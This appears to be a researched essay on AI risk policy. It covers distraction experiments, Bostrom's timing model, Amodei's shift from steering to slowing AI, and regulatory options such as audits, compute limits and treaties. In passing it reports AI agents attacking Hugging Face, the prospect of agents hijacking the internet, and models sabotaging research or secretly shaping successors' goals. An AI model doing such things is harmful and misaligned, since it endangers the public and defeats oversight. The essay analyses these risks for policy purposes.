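*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how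 likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

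In the second experiment, however, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the drop just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). The third experiment had more participants and found no such effect, so the drop was probably due to chance.

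The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. But five headlines can't reproduce years of news coverage, and the ratings measure opinions, not how anyone divides limited resources. People can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but a regulator has to divide its staff's time between them. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

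Critics also argue that talk of extinction serves AI companies. Lobbyists could use it to steer lawmakers towards rules for future systems and away from rules for products already on sale, even if public opinion never changed. Testing this would require records of grants, regulators' staffing and lobbying before and after extinction became a prominent topic.

Some work helps with both kinds of harm. Hall reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and the security company Trail of Bits, signed an open letter calling for collective action on cyberdefence. Better defences would protect companies now and might also make an AI takeover harder.

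### Bostrom's argument for speed

Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and he thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could cure both. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

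His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who always had a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying. If $x$ is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

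That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than the share of people who would die during that year but would have survived a launch. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But about 2% of people miss the benefit, because 2.5% die each year in the model and 80% of those would have survived a launch. The two effects nearly cancel out, and the best wait is eight months. The table shows results for other cases from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

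| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Some of these results are sensitive to their assumptions. If people value each future year of life 3% less than the year before, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year.

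The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives the average person 40 more years to live. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are still far from old age. With an annual death rate between 0.75% and 1%, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of about nine to eleven years in the eight-month case.

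A more detailed version of Bostrom's model assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the real system. Under this assumption, the best strategy is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumed these rates of safety progress because nobody has measured them. A pause before deployment would also do little to stop an AI that could already cause harm from inside the laboratory.

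Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor gain more from developing AI quickly than healthy young people, who can wait longer. He doesn't recommend a policy, and warns that a badly designed pause could move AI development into secret or military programmes.

Häggström objects that few people would accept anything like the risks in these models, and that Bostrom never mentions asking them. He thinks building superintelligence should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Commenting on the paper, Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI risk, argued that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and the survival of the world. Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

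Bostrom replied that he endorses this way of judging the question only as one part of a more complicated view. He also noted that people want their parents to live longer, which favours speed. That doesn't answer Häggström's point about consent, but consent wouldn't necessarily favour delay, since billions of people might want a cure for ageing if they thought the risk was low.

Bostrom's argument doesn't weaken the case for funding safety research. In his basic model, if the risk starts at 50%, research that makes it fall by 50% a year instead of 10% shortens the best wait before launch from 9.4 years to 3.9. It also reduces the risk at launch from about 19% to 3%. Slowing AI down is harder to justify on behalf of living people, because some of them would die waiting for a cure that superintelligence might have provided.

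## Is AI development a moving train that can only be steered?

AI development is only partly like a moving train that can only be steered. It keeps advancing because people approve money and chips for it every year, and a few governments could slow it by controlling the chips. But no company can stop it alone, and rival governments have little reason to trust each other to stop together. In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared AI to a bus and a train that people can steer but not stop. He now says people need to slow it down as well.

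### The bus and the train

Amodei used an earlier version of this metaphor, with a bus instead of a train, in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He wrote that the forces driving AI progress were too powerful to stop, but that people could still change the order in which they build things, the uses they choose and how they introduce AI to society. He was arguing for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, which he hoped would mature before the models became too powerful.

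A month later he compared AI development to a train instead. "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it," he said in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). The only thing that would work, he said, was to "steer it 10 degrees in a different direction". He was talking about jobs, not extinction, and had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. His ideas for steering included warning the public and taxing revenue from AI models at perhaps 3%.

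Neither remark mentions getting on board. Boarding a moving train to influence where it goes is a common figure of speech that seems to have no single source. The historian Howard Zinn used the title of his 1994 memoir, *You Can't Be Neutral on a Moving Train*, to make a different point, that people who do nothing are still carried along. Amodei (2026) gives a version of the boarding argument, without the train metaphor, when he explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* why he founded Anthropic. He expected competitors to copy the practices of a company that built AI carefully, so that the overall risk would be lower than if the company didn't exist.

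A train is a poor metaphor for the argument that AI development can be steered but not stopped, because a train driver controls the speed and not the direction. Railway staff outside the train usually set its direction by operating switches in the track. If the comparison held, AI companies could slow down or stop, and outsiders would decide where AI goes. A bus fits better because its driver can steer, but the driver can also brake.

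### Does AI development behave like a train?

The train comparison holds only if AI development would continue without anyone choosing to advance it and no one could slow or stop it. It also requires that the direction of development can be changed, that someone can gain control of it, and that outsiders are powerless to influence it.

Without new funding, AI development would slow down sooner than a train coasting without power, because somebody has to approve the money for each data centre and training run. But trained models and published methods would survive a spending freeze, and researchers would go on improving algorithms. If companies froze the size of their largest training runs, effective compute would grow only through better algorithms, about threefold a year instead of 13-fold. Progress that would have taken five years would then take nearly twelve, and probably longer if researchers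 also ran short of chips for experiments.

There are ways to slow AI development, but nobody has used them on the field as a whole. The companies that train the most capable models depend on very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest details. Amodei believes China is several years behind the United States in producing such chips in quantity (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

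The American government has already forced one company to withdraw AI models, at least briefly. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that in June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take models offline entirely. The White House had first threatened the controls after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. So a government can quickly stop people from using a model, but stopping a company from training the next one is harder, and stopping companies in other countries is much harder.

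Small slowdowns may achieve very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research, which Anthropic has agreed to try. If developers did this throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Postponing a pretraining run (the first, general stage of training a model) by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

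Several people can influence AI development, but none of them controls the whole industry. Amodei decides what Anthropic builds, but he has no say over what OpenAI, Google or Chinese companies build. Rogelberg (2025) quotes him as saying he is "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies".

People who take part in AI development have some influence over it, but they also speed it up. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that when Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company would do the same. Amodei accepts that a leading company can pull others towards better practices but also accelerates the field. If METR is right that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, that acceleration could be large. Even some people inside the industry want outside intervention. Carbon and Code's *The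 Wisdom of Slowmaxxing* reports that 1,268 people who work at leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to slow AI development.

Whether AI development can be steered depends partly on its speed, because changing course takes time. In April 2025 Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, at least three years before the means of checking it. Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that detects most problems by 2027, but the AI could already have arrived by then. Amodei hoped that chip controls would give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use some of it to catch up on interpretability. His argument that AI can be steered but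 not stopped therefore relied on being able to slow down a little.

### Karnofsky's ship

In the Cold Takes post *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, Holden Karnofsky compares the world to a ship and describes five ways of trying to improve life for the people on it. He meant them to cover all kinds of work, but they fit the argument over AI well. The examples in the last column are not his.

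| Attitude | On the ship | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rowing | Reach the current destination faster | Speed up AI so that its benefits come sooner |
| Steering | Navigate to a better destination | Work out how to control powerful AI before it arrives |
| Anchoring | Hold the ship in place | Ban AI more capable than today's |
| Equity | Make relations on board fairer | Tax AI companies and share the money |
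| Mutiny | Challenge the ship's purpose and its command | Take decisions about AI away from the companies building it |

Karnofsky's case for rowing is that growing wealth and better technology seem to have improved most people's lives over the last couple of centuries. He doesn't claim to know why, and he wouldn't count on this continuing if progress sped up dramatically. Steering has a poor record. He knows of hardly any cases in which people foresaw a particular development more than ten or twenty years ahead and successfully changed it, and he considers historical communism an embarrassing attempt. He still favours steering because he thinks advanced AI and climate change are easier to foresee than most past events were.

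He is less keen on anchoring because he expects the world to keep changing very fast whatever anyone does. He thinks equity has a very good record, citing civil rights movements and social safety nets. He is sceptical of mutiny, mainly because he has heard few specific proposals for what should replace the present system.

The ship metaphor requires fewer assumptions than the train metaphor. It leaves open where everyone is going and who decides, and rowers can stop rowing. But it has no obvious place for slowing down in order to steer. The closest match is making changes gradually so that people can correct course as they go, a mild form of anchoring that Karnofsky considers useful.

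In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and he favors regulation. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He thinks technology follows money and that regulation can change what makes money.

### How much can a metaphor change minds?

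The train is one of many analogies for AI. In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reviewed 55 of them and argued that they can influence policy at several stages, from the questions researchers study to the way judges apply old laws.

In the best-known experiment on metaphors and policy, from 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about rising crime in an invented city. About three-quarters of readers suggested more policing and punishment when the text called crime a beast, compared with a little over half when it called crime a virus. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments, adding a version without either metaphor, and found no difference between the versions. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported the effect again in 2015, using different measures.

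An earlier meta-analysis by Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard suggests that the true effect is usually small. They found metaphors slightly more persuasive than literal wording, with a correlation of 0.07, which is roughly the difference between 46.5% and 53.5% of readers agreeing with a claim.

A single remark comparing AI development to a train therefore probably changes few people's views on AI policy. The comparison might have more effect if executives and officials repeat it for years, especially if they start to plan around it, but experiments in which people read one short text can't measure that.

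### The case that nobody can stop it

Amodei made his fullest case for inevitability in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, because AI has enormous economic and military value and nobody could enforce an agreement. He saw room only for a "slight moderation", in which democracies could deny autocracies the chips they need and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

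This argument is convincing for a single company but less so for governments, because Amodei's own plan supplies some of the enforcement he thinks is missing. If the United States and its allies can control chips well enough to hold China back for years, they can probably also track chips well enough to detect a large violation of an agreement. A country could hide a training run by spreading it over many sites, but it would still need at least as many chips. The harder problem is that China is building up its own chip industry, so this kind of check would weaken over time. China would also want to check on American companies, which have plenty of chips.

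Amodei was also more certain about politics than he thought others should be about AI. He said that people who think AI will inevitably destroy humanity mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. His claim that governments could never be persuaded to stop is also an argument about incentives, about a situation no government has faced before.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei's essay doesn't even discuss building the capacity to slow down later if necessary. Someone who thinks a pause is impossible in 2026 could still want one to be possible in 2028.

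### Technologies that people held back

People have restrained powerful technologies before. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. After a 1987 treaty, almost every country stopped making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Many countries ban the cloning of human beings, and nobody is known to have done it. In 1974 biologists agreed to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and resumed them after working out safety rules.

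Each case had an advantage that AI lacks. Companies could replace the ozone-destroying chemicals with others, and cloning people would bring little profit or military power. The biologists were a small community and had far less money at stake than AI companies do. AI could be worth trillions of dollars a year, armies want it, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it.

Nuclear weapons are the closest match in military value, and like the most capable AI they need something scarce that few countries can make. But restraint was limited, because although the weapons spread slowly to new countries, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of them. A similar result for AI would leave a few countries racing each other, which is the danger Amodei describes. Biological weapons are a worse precedent, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then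 secretly ran a huge programme.

These cases refute the general claim that people can't hold back a useful technology, but they don't show that anyone could hold back AI for long. Delays and partial limits have a better record than complete halts.

### From steering to slowing down

During 2026, Amodei moved towards supporting restraints on AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he argued the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reported that he called on the industry to slow down on 12 September, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned.

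Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet using a network of hijacked computers.

He still thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

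Both of his reasons make slowing down more desirable, but neither directly makes it more feasible, and in January he had said it wasn't feasible. He may have come to believe that frightened competitors would cooperate. In January he had also allowed for much more significant action if there were stronger evidence of concrete danger, and the July attack may have been that evidence. Either way, his claim that slowing down wasn't feasible depended partly on what people wanted, which can change within months.

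Some AI company leaders said they wanted to slow down. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Karpf reports that Elon Musk also responded favourably. But it is easy to agree in public, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released new models that autumn.

In November Amodei still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that people must "not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down enough". He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. Anthropic could keep that promise, but his January argument implies that competitors would soon take its place.

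| Amodei's statement | Stopping AI | Slowing AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Impossible | Possible if democracies have a lead over China |
| January 2026 | Untenable | Only slightly, by denying chips to autocracies |
| September 2026 | Not what he proposes | Necessary |
| November 2026 | Infeasible and undesirable | Necessary |

Critics who are more worried about extinction think Amodei hasn't moved far enough. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he would pause AI research first and then try to negotiate with China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

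### Does believing it help to make it true?

Amodei has called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that nobody can slow AI may be self-fulfilling too, but only if companies or governments would slow down once they trusted others to do the same.

Suppose two companies each have to choose between slowing down and racing. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the company making the choice.

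| | Competitor slows | Competitor races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks its competitor will slow with probability $p$, slowing is worth $4p$ on average and racing is worth $3p + 2(1-p)$. Slowing is better only if $p$ is above two-thirds. Two companies that each give the other a 50% chance of slowing will therefore both race, confirming each other's pessimism, even though both would prefer to slow down together. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. A credible promise or an outside inspector could lead both companies to slow down without changing their preferences.

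If racing while the competitor slows is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner takes the whole market, then racing is better whatever the company expects its competitor to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so optimism about the competitor doesn't give the company a reason to slow down. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing companies that race.

Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have reportedly said they would stop if everyone else did. People in a stag hunt would say this, but someone in a prisoner's dilemma might too, since it sounds responsible and commits them to nothing. Coxon's account of colleagues who carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster is better evidence that this expectation affects what people do. The belief that AI is coming anyway is also convenient for anyone who profits from it, because it implies that nobody can be blamed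 for building it.

Less is known about how the American and Chinese governments see the choice. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would be useful in either game, so we can't tell from it whether either government would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same.

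## What should policy do if timelines are short but uncertain?

If superintelligence might arrive within a few years but could also take decades, governments should start early on measures that take a long time to prepare, and prefer those that would still be useful if superintelligence comes late. Better security at AI companies, outside assessment and an emergency power to stop a dangerous project meet both criteria. Treaties, bans and strict limits on AI research might prevent a worse disaster, but they have large downsides if dangerous AI is far off. By early December 2026, the American government had held back some models and obtained voluntary promises from six companies, but Congress had passed no law limiting superintelligence or AI that improves itself.

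### Lead time

A measure's lead time is the time from the decision to adopt it until it works. A government should start on a measure once its lead time is longer than the period in which superintelligence is unlikely enough to ignore.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a government wants a treaty with a rival, or security good enough to keep foreign spies from stealing AI models, and either would take three years. Suppose it also forecasts a 10% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2028 and 50% by 2031. If the government will accept no more than a 10% chance of being unprepared, it can count on only one year, so it should have started at the end of 2024.

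| Programme | Ready by the end of | Chance that superintelligence comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, started now | 2029 | 35% |
| Three years, started a year from now | 2030 | 43% |
| Three years, started two years from now | 2031 | 50% |
| One-year emergency version, started now | 2027 | 10% |

The three-year programme can't be ready within two years, so the 25% chance that superintelligence arrives by then is little reason to hurry with it. Starting now instead of next year helps if superintelligence arrives during 2030, which has a probability of 8%. The chance of a very early arrival is a reason to look for something quicker, even if it protects less well. A half-finished programme may also be useful, especially in security, where each fixed weakness helps, although a half-finished treaty usually achieves nothing.

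### Acting too early and acting too late

A government that acts too early wastes money and may delay useful products, but it can usually repeal the rule or close the programme. If it waits until people have permanently lost control of AI, it may never get another chance to act.

That difference favours acting early, though some early mistakes are also hard to undo. Officials who gain the power to stop AI projects might use it against political opponents and refuse to give it up. After a false alarm, the public may ignore the next warning. And if Bostrom is right that superintelligence could cure ageing, some people would die of ageing during a delay that turned out to be unnecessary.

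Acting now is worthwhile if

$$p \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the probability of the short timeline on which acting now makes a difference, $L$ is the loss it would avoid in that case, and $C$ is the extra cost of not waiting. In the example, $p$ is the 8%. Suppose that a programme ready in time cuts the chance of everyone's death by only 0.1 percentage points. In a country of 340 million people, starting a year sooner then saves about 27,000 lives in expectation. At $13 million each, they are worth around $350 billion before discounting.

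The extra cost of starting a year sooner is much smaller than the programme's whole budget. If the programme costs $100 billion, spending the money a year sooner costs about $7 billion in interest at 7%. If there is also a one-in-four chance that waiting would show the programme to be pointless, starting now wastes another $25 billion on average. The $32 billion total is still less than a tenth of the benefit.

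### When the condition gives the wrong answer

The calculation assumes that the measure helps. If an early rule fits the technology badly, $L$ may be zero or negative, and then a higher probability of a short timeline doesn't make the rule better.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei says he didn't support stricter laws in 2023 and 2024 because Anthropic expected serious risks but didn't know what form they would take or how best to test for them. He feared that a law written then would create pointless compliance work and miss the most important dangers. He mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Waiting gave him a clearer idea of what to regulate, but he now worries that the first government actions are at least a year behind AI's progress.

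Early rules can also protect the companies that helped shape them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed a federal framework for the most capable models. Smaller companies and developers of open models feared that the framework would entrench the leaders' closed models as "government-approved". According to a person familiar with the briefing, officials hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that determine which models the framework covers.

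Strict rules may also move AI development somewhere with less oversight, as Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, warn.

### Outside checks and the power to block a model

Transparency laws are the least demanding option for developers. They require companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Anthropic supported such laws in California, New York and Illinois. Outside assessors can check what companies disclose, as METR did at Anthropic. These measures produce evidence for later rules, but they don't stop anyone from building or releasing a dangerous model. Companies can also redact the most important findings.

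Even reporting rules can take years to put in place. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and that a "critical" incident still had no settled definition four years later.

Amodei now wants to go further and regulate AI models more like aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Either a public agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing. If the tests showed unacceptable danger, the government could block a model or reverse its release. To prevent favouritism, it could use these powers only for the four risks.

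Such a system would need a testing agency with enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a framework that requires a federal evaluator to test models before release but doesn't let it block them, and that allows developers to go ahead if the evaluator misses a deadline. Amodei's version includes the power to block releases, but that does little about a model that a company uses only for its own research.

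### Security before further progress

Paul Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their research secrets. He recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke to Patel as a private citizen. He fears that China could steal a superintelligence while an American company was still developing it. The company would then find it very hard to slow down, even if it saw its models going wrong, because somebody else would be running them too.

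On this view, security has to come first because any later attempt to slow down depends on it. Christiano also doubts that companies and governments would notice problems in time, and thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

The main difficulty with the pause is that good security could take years, and competitors who don't pause could catch up in that time without stealing anything. Somebody would also have to decide which work counts as algorithmic progress, since safety research often produces ideas that make models more capable. But companies could start the security work without a pause and without waiting for each other.

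### Less computing power for AI research

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists ways the US government could slow domestic AI development. The simplest would require companies to spend all their computing power serving customers with existing models, so they couldn't train better ones. The group sees this as a stopgap. A longer-lasting rule might reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable.

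Companies could relabel ordinary research as safety research, so the group would require them to publish the results and most of the code. A company that cheated would pay for the computing power and share the benefits with all its competitors. The rule could begin with a safety share of only 5%, to limit the losses if companies found a way around it.

Alternatively, companies could wait at least nine months after training a model before using it to help with AI research. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its aims. It would slow development most if AI was speeding up research quickly and very little if it wasn't, so sceptics who expect no such speed-up might accept it.

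The group would prefer that a government limit risk directly, if it could do so well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's illustration, a takeoff at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover. Good regulation keeps the United States ahead of China and reduces this chance to 40%, or about 1% a month for each of three companies.

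Three companies at that limit would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group admits that its threshold is enormously high, and that getting down to even 1% might be extremely difficult. The estimates would also be subjective, so companies would press assessors to lower them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

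Fixed limits on computing power are easier to check and treat every company alike. But most of the delay they create comes while AI is still fairly weak, and extra time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and researchers have better AI to help them. Chinese companies could also keep going, although the group argues that they would slow down too, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less capable. The group also thinks the government could impose its proposals with almost no preparation, which is a great advantage if timelines are short.

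### Treaties and bans

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an agreement between the United States and China called Plan A. In this scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

The United States and China would each put their AI chips in data centres that the other can audit, and auditors in chip factories would make sure new chips went there too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could then be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were under inspection. China would have similar assurance about American chips.

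The remaining 1.5% of chips could matter over ten years. If a secret project improved its algorithms threefold a year, then after just under four years it could do as much with that 1.5% as the whole country can with all its chips today. In practice it would take longer, because researchers need chips to develop better algorithms. One reader of *AI 2040* objected that the plan seems to assume that by 2028 politicians will see AI mainly as a race to superintelligence with China. The reader also thought a government that did believe this might simply take over the AI companies.

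Others would ban superintelligence, either permanently or until it can be built safely. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, called for prohibiting its development at least until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described as limited to one type of AI. Their bill would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

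A ban like this is hard to enforce because nobody can be sure in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. Regulators would have to ban something they can measure, such as training runs above a certain size, and would probably stop some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones. If lifting the ban requires scientific consensus, a few determined dissenters could keep it in place for decades, or a government could declare a consensus that doesn't exist.

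MIRI researchers make a more detailed proposal for an international halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and tracks chips to check compliance. Members would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The halt could last for decades.

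The proposal concedes that it would give up America's lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. It argues that these harms are worth accepting because a race to superintelligence would be even more dangerous. Someone who gives that race a 1% chance of ending in disaster would probably not accept them. The ban on research may also be harder to enforce than the limits on chips, because a small group can work on an algorithm without a data centre that anyone would notice.

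### Continuing at full speed

The Trump administration mostly favours fast development. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Supporters of this approach fear that rules would delay AI's benefits or hand the lead to China. Some would go further and launch a national project to win the race, which AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists as one of the rival plans.

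This approach avoids a lot of unnecessary cost if superintelligence is decades away or easy to make safe. But if superintelligence is two years away and hard to control, the government would have to invent its safeguards during the emergency. A bigger lead over China would help only if somebody used part of it to slow down and make AI safer.

### What governments have done

In practice, the administration has sometimes intervened. Besides the June export controls that led Anthropic to take models offline, it asked OpenAI that month to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. By August, ARI (2026) wrote, officials were regularly preventing releases based on criteria they hadn't specified. Companies can't plan for secret criteria, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply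 them fairly.

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

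On the same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. Anyone drafting a law against superintelligence now has to specify that it doesn't cover ordinary AI such as spam filters.

In October the president announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. It soon told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December the White House published the dates it had agreed with the six companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

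| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The deadlines are short enough to matter even if superintelligence is close. However, the promises are still voluntary, and the auditors don't have to finish their work by any set date.

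Congress has moved more slowly. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that none of three AI bills had a timetable for a vote. One early obstacle was disagreement over whether federal law should override state law. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, opposed a bipartisan compromise called the Great American AI Act as drafted, partly because it would have overridden too many state laws.

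By December there were three more serious bills, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before any release of an advanced model. SAFE, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use.

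SAFE is also the first of these bills to deal directly with AI that improves AI. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or how much computing power and other inputs go into developing them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

But most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028, and the government in the earlier example sees a 25% chance that superintelligence will have arrived by then. The emergency power to order a halt would be available almost immediately, so it could be used even if timelines are short.

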